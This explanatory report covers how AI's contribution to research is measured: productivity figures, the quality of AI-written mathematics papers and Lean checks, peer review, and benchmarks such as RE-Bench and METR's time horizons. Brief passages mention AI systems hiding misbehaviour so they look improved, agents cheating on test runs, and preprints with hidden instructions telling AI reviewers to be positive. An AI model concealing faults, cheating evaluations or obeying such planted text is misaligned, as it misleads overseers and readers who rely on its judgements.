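# Measuring AI's contribution to research: the quality of AI-generated work, researcher productivity, AI acceleration and benchmarks for alignment research

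## What there is to measure when AI does research

AI systems now help at every stage of scientific research, from suggesting hypotheses to drafting papers, and AI companies use them to build newer systems. Economists, AI companies and research institutes have tried to measure how much this helps. They count papers and lines of code, compare people working with and without AI, set test problems for AI models, survey researchers, and estimate how fast AI is improving. Each method measures something different, and people often cite a result about one thing as if it were conclusive evidence about another.

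AI research and development (AI R&D) and alignment research get special attention. AI R&D means building and improving AI systems, including work on both capabilities and safety. Alignment research is the part of AI R&D that aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. AI's help with AI R&D could compound, since a better model can help build an even better one. But much of the available data comes from scientists in general, who are easier to study than the staff of a few secretive AI companies.

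### The steps of research

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and sorted the answers into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. A slightly different cut suits science as a whole: choosing a question, designing an experiment, running it, analysing the results, writing them up and checking them. (Real projects loop. A strange result in the analysis sends people back to the design.)

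Many scientists use AI when choosing a research question. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that 68% of the scientists it studied used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. Those who were still exploring often asked ChatGPT to propose something to investigate, while those with a specific question had usually brought the question themselves and wanted it refined or criticised.

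Researchers now give some of this work to AI agents, which Owen defines as systems that use a language model for reasoning and add features such as working memory or tool use. Google DeepMind describes the case of the microbiologist José Penadés, whose team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before the team had published its result, Penadés described the problem to the company's agent, Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, with the team's own at the top. The company thinks this suggestion would have saved the team years, which may be right, but someone would still have had to prove the explanation.

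In AI R&D, designing an experiment largely means writing and debugging code, which is where AI is most used in daily practice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50% for the AI-generated share of new code at Google. Running the experiment means launching the program and watching for crashes, which an agent can also do. Chemists and biologists, by contrast, have to handle samples. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes scientists who use AI heavily but get less from it in lab work.

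*How scientists use Claude* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, shows this unevenness. It sorts about 207,000 research sessions with Anthropic's model Claude by kind of task and compares them with estimates of how researchers divide their research time. The figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), except those for writing, which come from a Korean-language summary by 박 (2026), *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

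| Task | Researchers' time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |

Anthropic's 4.2% for ideas is consistent with OpenAI's 68% because OpenAI counted people who used AI for ideas, while Anthropic counted sessions mainly about ideas. A scientist who brainstorms with AI once a month and cleans data with it every day would count toward OpenAI's figure, but few of their sessions would count toward Anthropic's.

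Researchers use AI to check scientific work, and they also spend time checking AI's answers. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026), a language model reran the calculations in 4,452 published economics replication packages (the data and code that accompany an article) and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). This is not an error rate for economics, because a discrepancy may not be an error that matters. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article on the OpenAI study, reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in the study had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts. It also reports that about 45% of the scientists surveyed said the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited ChatGPT's value.

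### Four quantities that people confuse

A hypothetical lab of ten people runs 100 experiments a year, and twenty give promising results. The lab has just enough staff and equipment to repeat those twenty carefully, and the four that hold up are its discoveries. The lab then adopts AI agents and runs 200 experiments a year. Forty look promising, but the lab can still repeat only twenty, and four hold up. It now runs twice as many experiments but makes the same number of discoveries, and twenty promising results a year are left unrepeated.

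One thing to measure is the *quality of a single output*, meaning how good one paper, proof or dataset is on its own. The lab's papers may well have improved, with cleaner statistics and clearer prose, even though there are still four of them.

The *ability of a model* is what an AI system can do under test conditions. This ability can increase without changing a lab's results. Suppose the supplier releases a new version that solves twice as many test problems in experimental design. It gives the lab better designs, but only for experiments the lab has no capacity to follow up.

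*Productivity* is what a person or team gets done in a given time, and the answer depends on what one counts. Experiments per person have gone from 10 to 20 a year. Discoveries per person have stayed at 0.4. Both are honest productivity figures, and a press release will presumably use the former. (The usual word for the gain is "uplift", which has several definitions for exactly this reason.)

Another thing to measure is the *pace of a whole field*. If the lab hired more people to repeat experiments and its discoveries rose to eight, the field might hardly speed up, because rivals would have found some of the same things a few months later. The field can also speed up when this lab doesn't, for instance because the other labs bought more computers.

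The lab is stuck because one step limits the rest. A rule from computer science, Amdahl's law, gives the arithmetic for a project whose steps follow one another. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If experiments take half the time and AI doubles their speed, the project goes 1.33 times as fast. Even infinitely fast experiments would only double the project's speed. The imaginary lab speeds up less than the formula predicts, because its repeat experiments were already running at full capacity and additional candidates join the queue.

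Something like this seems to be happening to real scientists. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 of them, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery still depends on tasks AI may not yet do very well. The experiment in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) is a closer match. After six months, 400 social scientists who received Claude Code had started 14% more empirical projects than a comparison group, but had not submitted or posted more papers than that group. Six months is a short time to produce a social science paper, so the extra projects may still lead to some.

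The same totals could also arise if a lab tries its best ideas first and AI has only made it easier to try the poor ones. Hiring people to repeat experiments would help a lab with a backlog of results waiting to be repeated, but not one whose remaining ideas are poor.

### How to tell whether anything changed

People care about discoveries, but discoveries are rare, so counting them gives only an imprecise measure of AI's effect. Suppose an outsider sees four discoveries in the year before AI and four in the year after, and assumes that discoveries arrive at random around a steady underlying rate. The best estimate of the ratio of the new rate to the old is 1, but the 95% *confidence interval* runs from about 0.19 to 5.4. (A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies.) These counts are consistent with AI having either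 doubled or halved the lab's productivity. For experiments, under the same assumption, the interval is roughly 1.6 to 2.6.

People therefore use a *proxy*, a quantity they measure because they cannot measure the one they want. Before AI, the number of experiments was a decent proxy for discoveries in the imaginary lab, which ran 25 experiments for each discovery. With AI, it runs 50 for each discovery, so the relation that made the proxy useful has changed. This can happen to any proxy for research output when AI makes the proxy easier to produce but leaves the output itself as hard to produce as before.

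Other changes can also skew a before-and-after comparison. For example, the lab may have hired a brilliant postdoc in the same month that it bought the AI. A *randomized trial* deals with this by using chance to decide who gets AI, so that with enough participants the brilliant postdocs are spread fairly evenly across both groups. The result can still be misleading if the people who refuse to join differ from those who take part. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that more and more software developers refused to join its study because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers are plausibly the ones who gain most from AI, and the researchers think their estimate of the speed-up was too low as a result.

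That is a problem of *external validity*, the degree to which a result from a test or experiment holds in real work. *Benchmarks* have the same problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so it is easy to repeat and its scores are easy to compare across models. Chan and colleagues object that most benchmarks relevant to AI R&D test software engineering and neglect the choice of research ideas. They also object that it is unclear how far a high score translates into productivity once a model has to fit into a workplace.

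Scoring also needs a *ground truth*, the correct answer to compare a result with. In Anthropic's study of Claude sessions, a language model sorted the sessions by scientific field and task. To measure how often it was wrong, the researchers generated 5,000 artificial transcripts whose correct labels they knew in advance. 박 reports that the model picked the right field for 83% of them and the right task for 69%, or 64% after excluding transcripts where the label's wording had leaked into the text. Nobody can create a ground truth this way for a research question that is still open.

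### When the measure becomes the target

A measure that people use as a target tends to stop being a good measure, which economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose the head of the imaginary lab is pleased with the 200 experiments and starts paying a bonus for each one. The easiest way to earn it is to split one experiment into three, or to have an agent run variations that nobody needs. The count was a reasonable guide to discoveries while nobody had a reason to inflate it, but now it rises to 600 and is almost useless as a guide. Raising a score in ways that do not serve its purpose is *metric gaming*, and it requires no bad faith. A developer who trains a model on problems resembling a benchmark gets a similar result.

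This problem predates AI. Aiken and colleagues argue in Issues in Science and Technology (2026) that narrow measures of scientific productivity and the pressure to publish reward speed and volume, which makes AI tools attractive regardless of how they affect rigour or understanding.

### Who needs the numbers

An employer or funder has to decide whether to pay for more AI, more people, or better equipment for the step that is holding up the work. To do that, they need to measure productivity by the results they value and have some idea of where work is waiting. A count of experiments would lead the funder of the imaginary lab to buy more agents.

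Several AI companies have written safety frameworks in which the ability to automate AI R&D triggers stronger safety and security measures. These companies need to know early how well a model can do this, preferably before they use it internally, and later whether progress has sped up. They miss the trigger if they underestimate the model's ability, and slow down unnecessarily if they overestimate it. Chan and colleagues write that governments may have to decide what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI R&D, and where to set regulatory thresholds.

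The hardest case is deciding whether to hand alignment research itself to AI. The quality of each output matters enormously, because a developer who accepts a false finding that a model is safe may deploy the model, whereas the imaginary lab wastes some time if it accepts a false discovery. Ground truth is also scarce. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, since an AI system that hides its misbehaviour can look like one that has improved.

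### The CSET workshop

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed-door meeting on the automation of AI R&D with people from leading AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, using "AI R&D" more narrowly to mean work that improves capabilities. It concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for measuring, understanding or forecasting the progress of automation, and proposes fourteen indicators to collect.

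They also concluded that new data might not settle the argument. Participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting a plateau, and each camp's assumptions let it explain away awkward evidence. In 2025, for example, models were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. The slow camp took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the fast camp blamed poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. When AI took over a growing share of tasks, the fast camp saw a process that would speed itself up. The slow camp answered that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and grade, so quick progress on them only meant reaching the next obstacle sooner. The two camps would also disagree about the imaginary lab, with the fast camp expecting next year's agents to clear the drawer and the slow camp saying that the drawer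 was always the hard part.

Participants still wanted the data. Toner and colleagues suggest a partial solution: rank the tasks of AI R&D in levels, from engineering through conducting experiments and coming up with ideas to setting strategy, and measure how long AI takes to get from one level to the next. They warn that the upper levels may yield little data until shortly before full automation.

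## Judging the quality of a finished piece of AI research

A research paper can be good in at least four ways. It is *correct* if its claims are true and its proof or data support them. It is *novel* if nobody had the result before. It is *important* to the extent that other results or people's actions depend on what it finds. And it is *useful* to other researchers if they can build on it, which takes a method or dataset they can borrow, or at least a write-up they can follow.

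A paper can be correct, new or useful without being the other two. For example, a computer can add pairs of 100-digit numbers and prove that each sum is right. Each proof is correct and almost certainly new, but nobody needs it.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found existing solutions on the internet, as Olson (2025) recounts in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*. Finding a forgotten solution helps anyone working on the problem, but the solution isn't new.

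A flawed experiment can also lead to useful work. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how language models improve with size, data and computing power. Their results implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times as large. Two years later a DeepMind team put the figure at a little over three, and other researchers have since traced the discrepancy to how Kaplan's team set up its training runs. A reviewer who spotted the flaw in 2020 might have rejected the paper, yet developers have relied ever since on its main idea, that they can predict a model's performance before training it.

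No way of judging a paper covers all four properties.

| Way of judging | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Any gap in the logic | A theorem that is misstated, trivial or already known |
| Replication | Coding slips and lucky results | A design mistake that the repeat shares |
| Blind expert rating | Dull or familiar ideas | Flaws that appear only when someone does the work |
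| Peer review | Weak evidence, unclear writing, missing prior work | Errors deep inside a long proof or a large program |
| Automated review | Slips and mismatches in the text | Whether anybody should care |
| Later use by others | Work that nobody can build on | Good work that nobody has noticed yet |

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, with results on 372 open problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), so it produced results on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI reports in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average.

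*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions by OpenAI's account and another 27% as solutions of special cases. It also grades individual results separately on significance, originality, follow-up work and practical use. One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had never before excluded a strip of any fixed width.

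Leech and colleagues called the significance of this result unprecedented and cited an existing follow-up paper. On originality, they quoted the verdict "nothing much", with a question mark, because the proof mainly combines two existing methods. They judged that it had no practical value because the algorithms it would improve have fast alternatives.

Even specialists may struggle to grade originality. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses, Roman Sauer wrote that the model had used one of his favourite tricks in its answers to two unrelated problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative", though an unkind reader could say the model was just reusing a known trick. A new result can come from old methods, and it seems fair to count a surprising combination of them as new, but then two honest graders can give the same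 paper very different marks.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after posting them. One had a sign error that broke its argument, and the other two depended on its construction, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised fourteen more within days, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Together these make up 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that counts only the problems people found in the first few days. Some of the fourteen may have needed only trivial repairs, and Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics.

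The three withdrawals also show how errors spread when one model writes papers that rely on each other. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release, as Leech and colleagues point out, so a reader has to check three papers before trusting it.

### What a formal check guarantees

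None of the three withdrawn papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. An author writes the theorem in Lean, then writes the proof as a chain of very small steps. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts every step, the theorem as written follows from the axioms, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

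Formal verification can settle questions that human readers leave unresolved for years. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof had problems, which Helfgott believed he had fixed, and it grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a formal check confirmed the proof in November 2026. The article also describes how the startup Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof ran to tens of thousands of pages. Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all of them minor and correctable. Human referees had evidently missed many small mistakes, though they were right about the main result.

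Lean's kernel can't check whether the author wrote down the right theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a formalization expert at Imperial College London, gives a short Lean version that looks right at first glance. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false.

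That slip would be noticed quickly, because nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author accidentally requires *n* to be both at least 3 and at most 2. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is vacuously true, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

An expert can read a short statement and see such problems. The statement of the zeta-function result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition from Lean's main library, which human experts have checked. But Buzzard cites a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of new definitions. Axiom's classification takes about 5,600 lines to define its terms, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the hardest definitions. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is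 right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for a classification, which is a complete list, because an error in the list would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

A Lean proof may also cover only part of a paper. By Buzzard's count, about 45% of the October manuscripts came with some Lean code. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete certificate at 42%, and Quanta Magazine reported that about a third of the results had formal proofs. These figures presumably differ partly because they count different things. Buzzard found that among 290 theorems with Lean code, the code for about 38 does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. In December 2026 the company posted six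 papers on four-dimensional spheres. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted one counterexample to a famous conjecture, while the papers describe infinitely many.

The code and the paper can also differ in smaller ways. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's paper with its Lean version. One lemma assumes four additional derivatives of a function in the paper but five in Lean, so the Lean lemma is weaker. The Lean theorem can still be right, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why it holds will be relying on a step that no computer has checked.

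Somebody also has to run the code. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the company had to give Buzzard access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean itself has had a soundness bug, a fault that could make it accept a false proof. Buzzard still considers Lean code an important signal once people have done these tests, and expects most of OpenAI's Lean code to pass them.

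Even a perfect check of correctness doesn't measure a result's importance. Lean would accept the hundred-digit sums, for example. The September Navier–Stokes proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the version it proved, with an outside force, as less interesting than the version without one, which is the subject of a million-dollar prize. Alpöge posted an AI-assisted proof of that version in November.

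### Repeating an experiment

Most research outside mathematics has no proof to check, so people test it by repeating the work. The easiest way is to rerun the original code on the original data and see whether the published numbers come out, as Schwartz and colleagues did for thousands of economics articles. A more demanding way is to collect new data and see whether the result was luck. In AI research, collecting new data may only require another training run, so an agent can do much of the repetition.

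Repeating a study copies its design, including any mistakes. A team that reran Kaplan's experiments in 2020 with the same settings would have confirmed the wrong advice about model size. The DeepMind team got a different answer because it designed different experiments.

### Asking experts what matters

The October release drew strong opinions about its importance. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said the same work by a human would have meant "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics, according to The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026). Xiaolei Wu wrote in Proofs and Prompts that the list included almost all the major open problems in group theory, and that people in other fields were still insisting the solved problems had never been that important.

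When AI solves a famous math problem, one can determine the quality of the result from what mathematicians said about the problem beforehand. Most papers don't answer a famous question, so someone has to rate them from scratch, preferably without knowing who or what wrote them.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first such comparison between AI and expert ideas. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Forty-nine of them each wrote a research idea, and a language model wrote ideas on the same topics. The team put all the ideas into the same format and style to hide whether a person or the model had written them, and 79 researchers scored them blind on a ten-point scale. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant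 difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility.

The study rated proposals, and a proposal can sound exciting because nobody has found its flaws yet. So in 2025 the same researchers published a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, in which 43 experts each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from the first study and writing a short paper on it. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind. Scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the human ideas ended up ahead on many measures.

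The ideas came from a 2024 system, so this doesn't show how good current models are. But it is evidence against using ratings of ideas as a proxy for the quality of research. The raters changed their minds even about novelty, which one might expect them to judge well from a proposal.

### AI papers in peer review

In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI tested whether a paper by its AI Scientist, a system that runs a project from idea to manuscript, could pass peer review. With the organizers' permission, it sent three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. This was a modest milestone, because workshops accept a far larger share of submissions than the main conference, and Sakana itself judged that none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard.

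Later that year the Agents4Science conference asked for papers with AI systems as lead authors, used AI systems as reviewers, and accepted 48 of more than 300 submissions. The astrophysicist Risa Wechsler, who reviewed some of them, found them technically correct but neither interesting nor important.

AI papers have since done better. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) writes that work at the level of major theoretical computer science conferences, done almost entirely by AI, is becoming more common. Peer-reviewed journals have accepted proofs from Axiom's system, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). The system writes the proofs in Lean and human mathematicians write the explanations, so referees can spend less time checking the logic and more time judging whether the results are worth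 publishing.

Without a formal check, experts are still needed to judge whether a result is correct, and even the company submitting it can misjudge it. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems from leading mathematicians. The company noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. It first claimed six solutions, then withdrew one, leaving the five reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*.

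Acceptance is a noisy signal for human papers as well. In 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same 882 submissions. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and each rejected about half the papers the other accepted. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence about an AI system, and a developer who submits many papers will get some accepted by luck.

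### AI as the reviewer

Automated reviewers could make judging research take as little effort as writing it. Si, Yang and Hashimoto tested language models as judges of the research ideas in their study, and the best model agreed with the human experts about 53% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. The experts agreed with each other only about 56% of the time, so their judgements were a weak standard for testing the models.

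AI reviewers seem to do better when the task is specific. In 2025, ICLR ran a randomized trial in which an AI system commented on human reviewers' drafts, for instance where a criticism was vague. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. In the Navier–Stokes case, the critics asked a ChatGPT model to compare OpenAI's paper with its Lean code, and in under four minutes it found that the paper assumed four derivatives while the code assumed five. Checking for such a mismatch has a definite answer, unlike judging which idea deserves a year of someone's time.

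Authors can also write papers to game automated reviewers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive. Conferences disagree about how much AI use to allow in reviewing. AISTATS 2027, a conference on AI and statistics, forbids reviewers to generate reviews with a language model or delegate their judgement to one. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets reviewers use AI to check correctness and search earlier work, as long as they evaluate the paper themselves and disclose how they used AI.

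### Waiting to see who uses it

Later use by other researchers is the most direct evidence of usefulness, and it can overturn early opinions about importance. This evidence takes years to collect, and AI can distort citations, the usual measure of it. Leech and colleagues note that four other manuscripts in the October release cite the zeta-function paper. That may be a good sign mathematically, but the same model wrote all five. When a system produces hundreds of papers at once, they can accumulate many citations from each other before any human has read them.

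Some mathematicians also think it isn't enough for a theorem to be true and widely cited. Nicholas Williams wrote in Proofs and Prompts that the end goal must always be human understanding. The quality of the writing matters a great deal by that standard, and Henry Wilton thought it varied wildly after a quick look at the October papers.

### More papers than people can read

Wilton expected that checking and understanding the proofs would take months, although the model had needed only about three hours of computing per result on average. Expert attention was scarce before AI too, but papers took long enough to write that their number stayed in some proportion to the number of readers.

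*Explaining the New Policies*, by the organizers of STOC, says that AI lets people produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. For 2027 the organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600, and perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions. Submissions to ICLR rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

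STOC's committee has 99 members. If each paper needs three readers and the committee does all the reading, each member must read about 24 papers when there are 800 and about 50 when there are 1,665. Committees also call on outside reviewers, but other growing conferences are probably asking the same people.

STOC's new rules, which the organizers describe as experiments, limit each author to five submissions. All listed authors must be human, their names are visible to reviewers, and every submission is public. The organizers hope that people will be more careful with work that appears publicly under their names. Because submissions are public, reviewers can also put them into an AI system without breaking confidentiality. However, submissions are no longer anonymous, so a famous name may now help a weak paper.

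Each submission also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the work. For 1,665 papers that would come to between 555 and 833 hours. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch any of it, but allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. This is reasonable for a conference that wants speakers who can answer questions, but it is an odd test of the research. Reviewers may reject a correct and important proof because its author can't explain it, and accept a minor result from a fluent author.

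ICLR 2027 limits each author to 20 papers, or to one if they have never published at a major conference in AI or a neighbouring field. Such a limit saves reviewers' time because nobody has to read the papers it excludes, but it can favour good papers only if authors choose their own best work to submit.

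## Tests of a model's research ability

A model's *research ability* is what it can do under test conditions, with given tools, a limited budget and a rule for scoring the result. Its practical contribution also depends on which jobs people give it and whether anyone has time to follow up its results. Famous successes are a poor guide to ability because people seldom hear about the failures, though OpenAI did disclose how many mathematics problems its model had attempted for the October release. In a test, the testers choose the problems beforehand and count every failure.

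### How to build a scored task

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) include the instructions for a research task they wrote but left out of their benchmark. The participant must choose 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about five billion, taken from web pages in nine languages.

The *environment* is everything the participant can use: the text pool, the internet, one H100 (a powerful AI chip) and a fixed program that trains a small language model on the chosen text. The *budget* is 40 hours on that chip. The *scoring rule* measures how badly the trained model predicts new text in each language, and gives all nine languages equal weight. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share of the training text would mean repeating the same Zulu pages nearly five times. A good participant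 has to find out whether that much repetition improves the score.

After each attempt, the participant sees a score on some validation texts. The final score is computed on hidden test texts, because a participant could otherwise try hundreds of small changes and keep the ones that happened to suit the validation texts.

Testers also need a *human baseline*, because an error of 3.8 means little by itself. Jaffe and Sherburn set a deliberately weak solution at 0 and the best expert's solution at 1:

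score = (result − weak result) / (expert result − weak result).

If the weak solution has an error of 5.0, the expert's 4.0 and the model's 3.8, the model scores 1.2.

### From RE-Bench to open-ended research

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, consists of seven machine learning engineering problems, such as making a program run faster on an AI chip. It uses a scale like the one above, on which a reference solution scores 1. METR had 61 human experts attempt the problems. With two hours each, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with a total of 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high.

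OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build accurate predictive models. An agent succeeds if its entry would have won a medal against the human entrants. The best agent in the original paper managed this in 17% of the competitions, and an agent called ML-Master 2.0 reached 56% in early 2026. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine learning papers by writing the code from scratch. A language model marks each attempt against a rubric, with 8,316 items across the 20 papers. The best agent in the original paper scored 21%.

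These older scores badly understate what current models can do. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on the model's ability. But on a separate open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

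METR has since tested more of the research process. Its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1 included Sunlight, a task in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report, and a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on a broader suite. In one of its tasks, models design new AI evaluations, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

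### The time horizon

Medal rates and rubric scores have no common unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed human working time as a common measure. A model's *50% time horizon* is the time human experts take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long the model itself works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

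To estimate a horizon, METR first pays skilled programmers to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another four hours, the task counts as two hours long. METR then runs the AI agent six times on each task and checks for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, it fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve as

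log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time. α is higher for a more capable model, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4, so they halve each time task length doubles (β in the formula is about 0.69). The model's 50% horizon is two hours, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Someone who can easily check and retry the work may care about the 50% horizon, while someone who needs to rely on the work will care more about the 80% horizon.

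A model's chance of success on a particular task at its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. How long a task takes people evidently leaves out a good deal of what makes it hard for a model.

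In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours according to the newsletter Understanding AI. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

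The intervals became so wide because models improved beyond what the longest tasks could measure. The suite that METR used until then had 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Only 31 took more than eight hours, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Suppose a new model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 32 hours if its odds of success halve with each further doubling in task length, 16 hours if they fall to a quarter, and about 118 hours if they fall by only 30%. Choosing between these estimates requires longer tasks, and making such tasks means paying experts to work on them for days.

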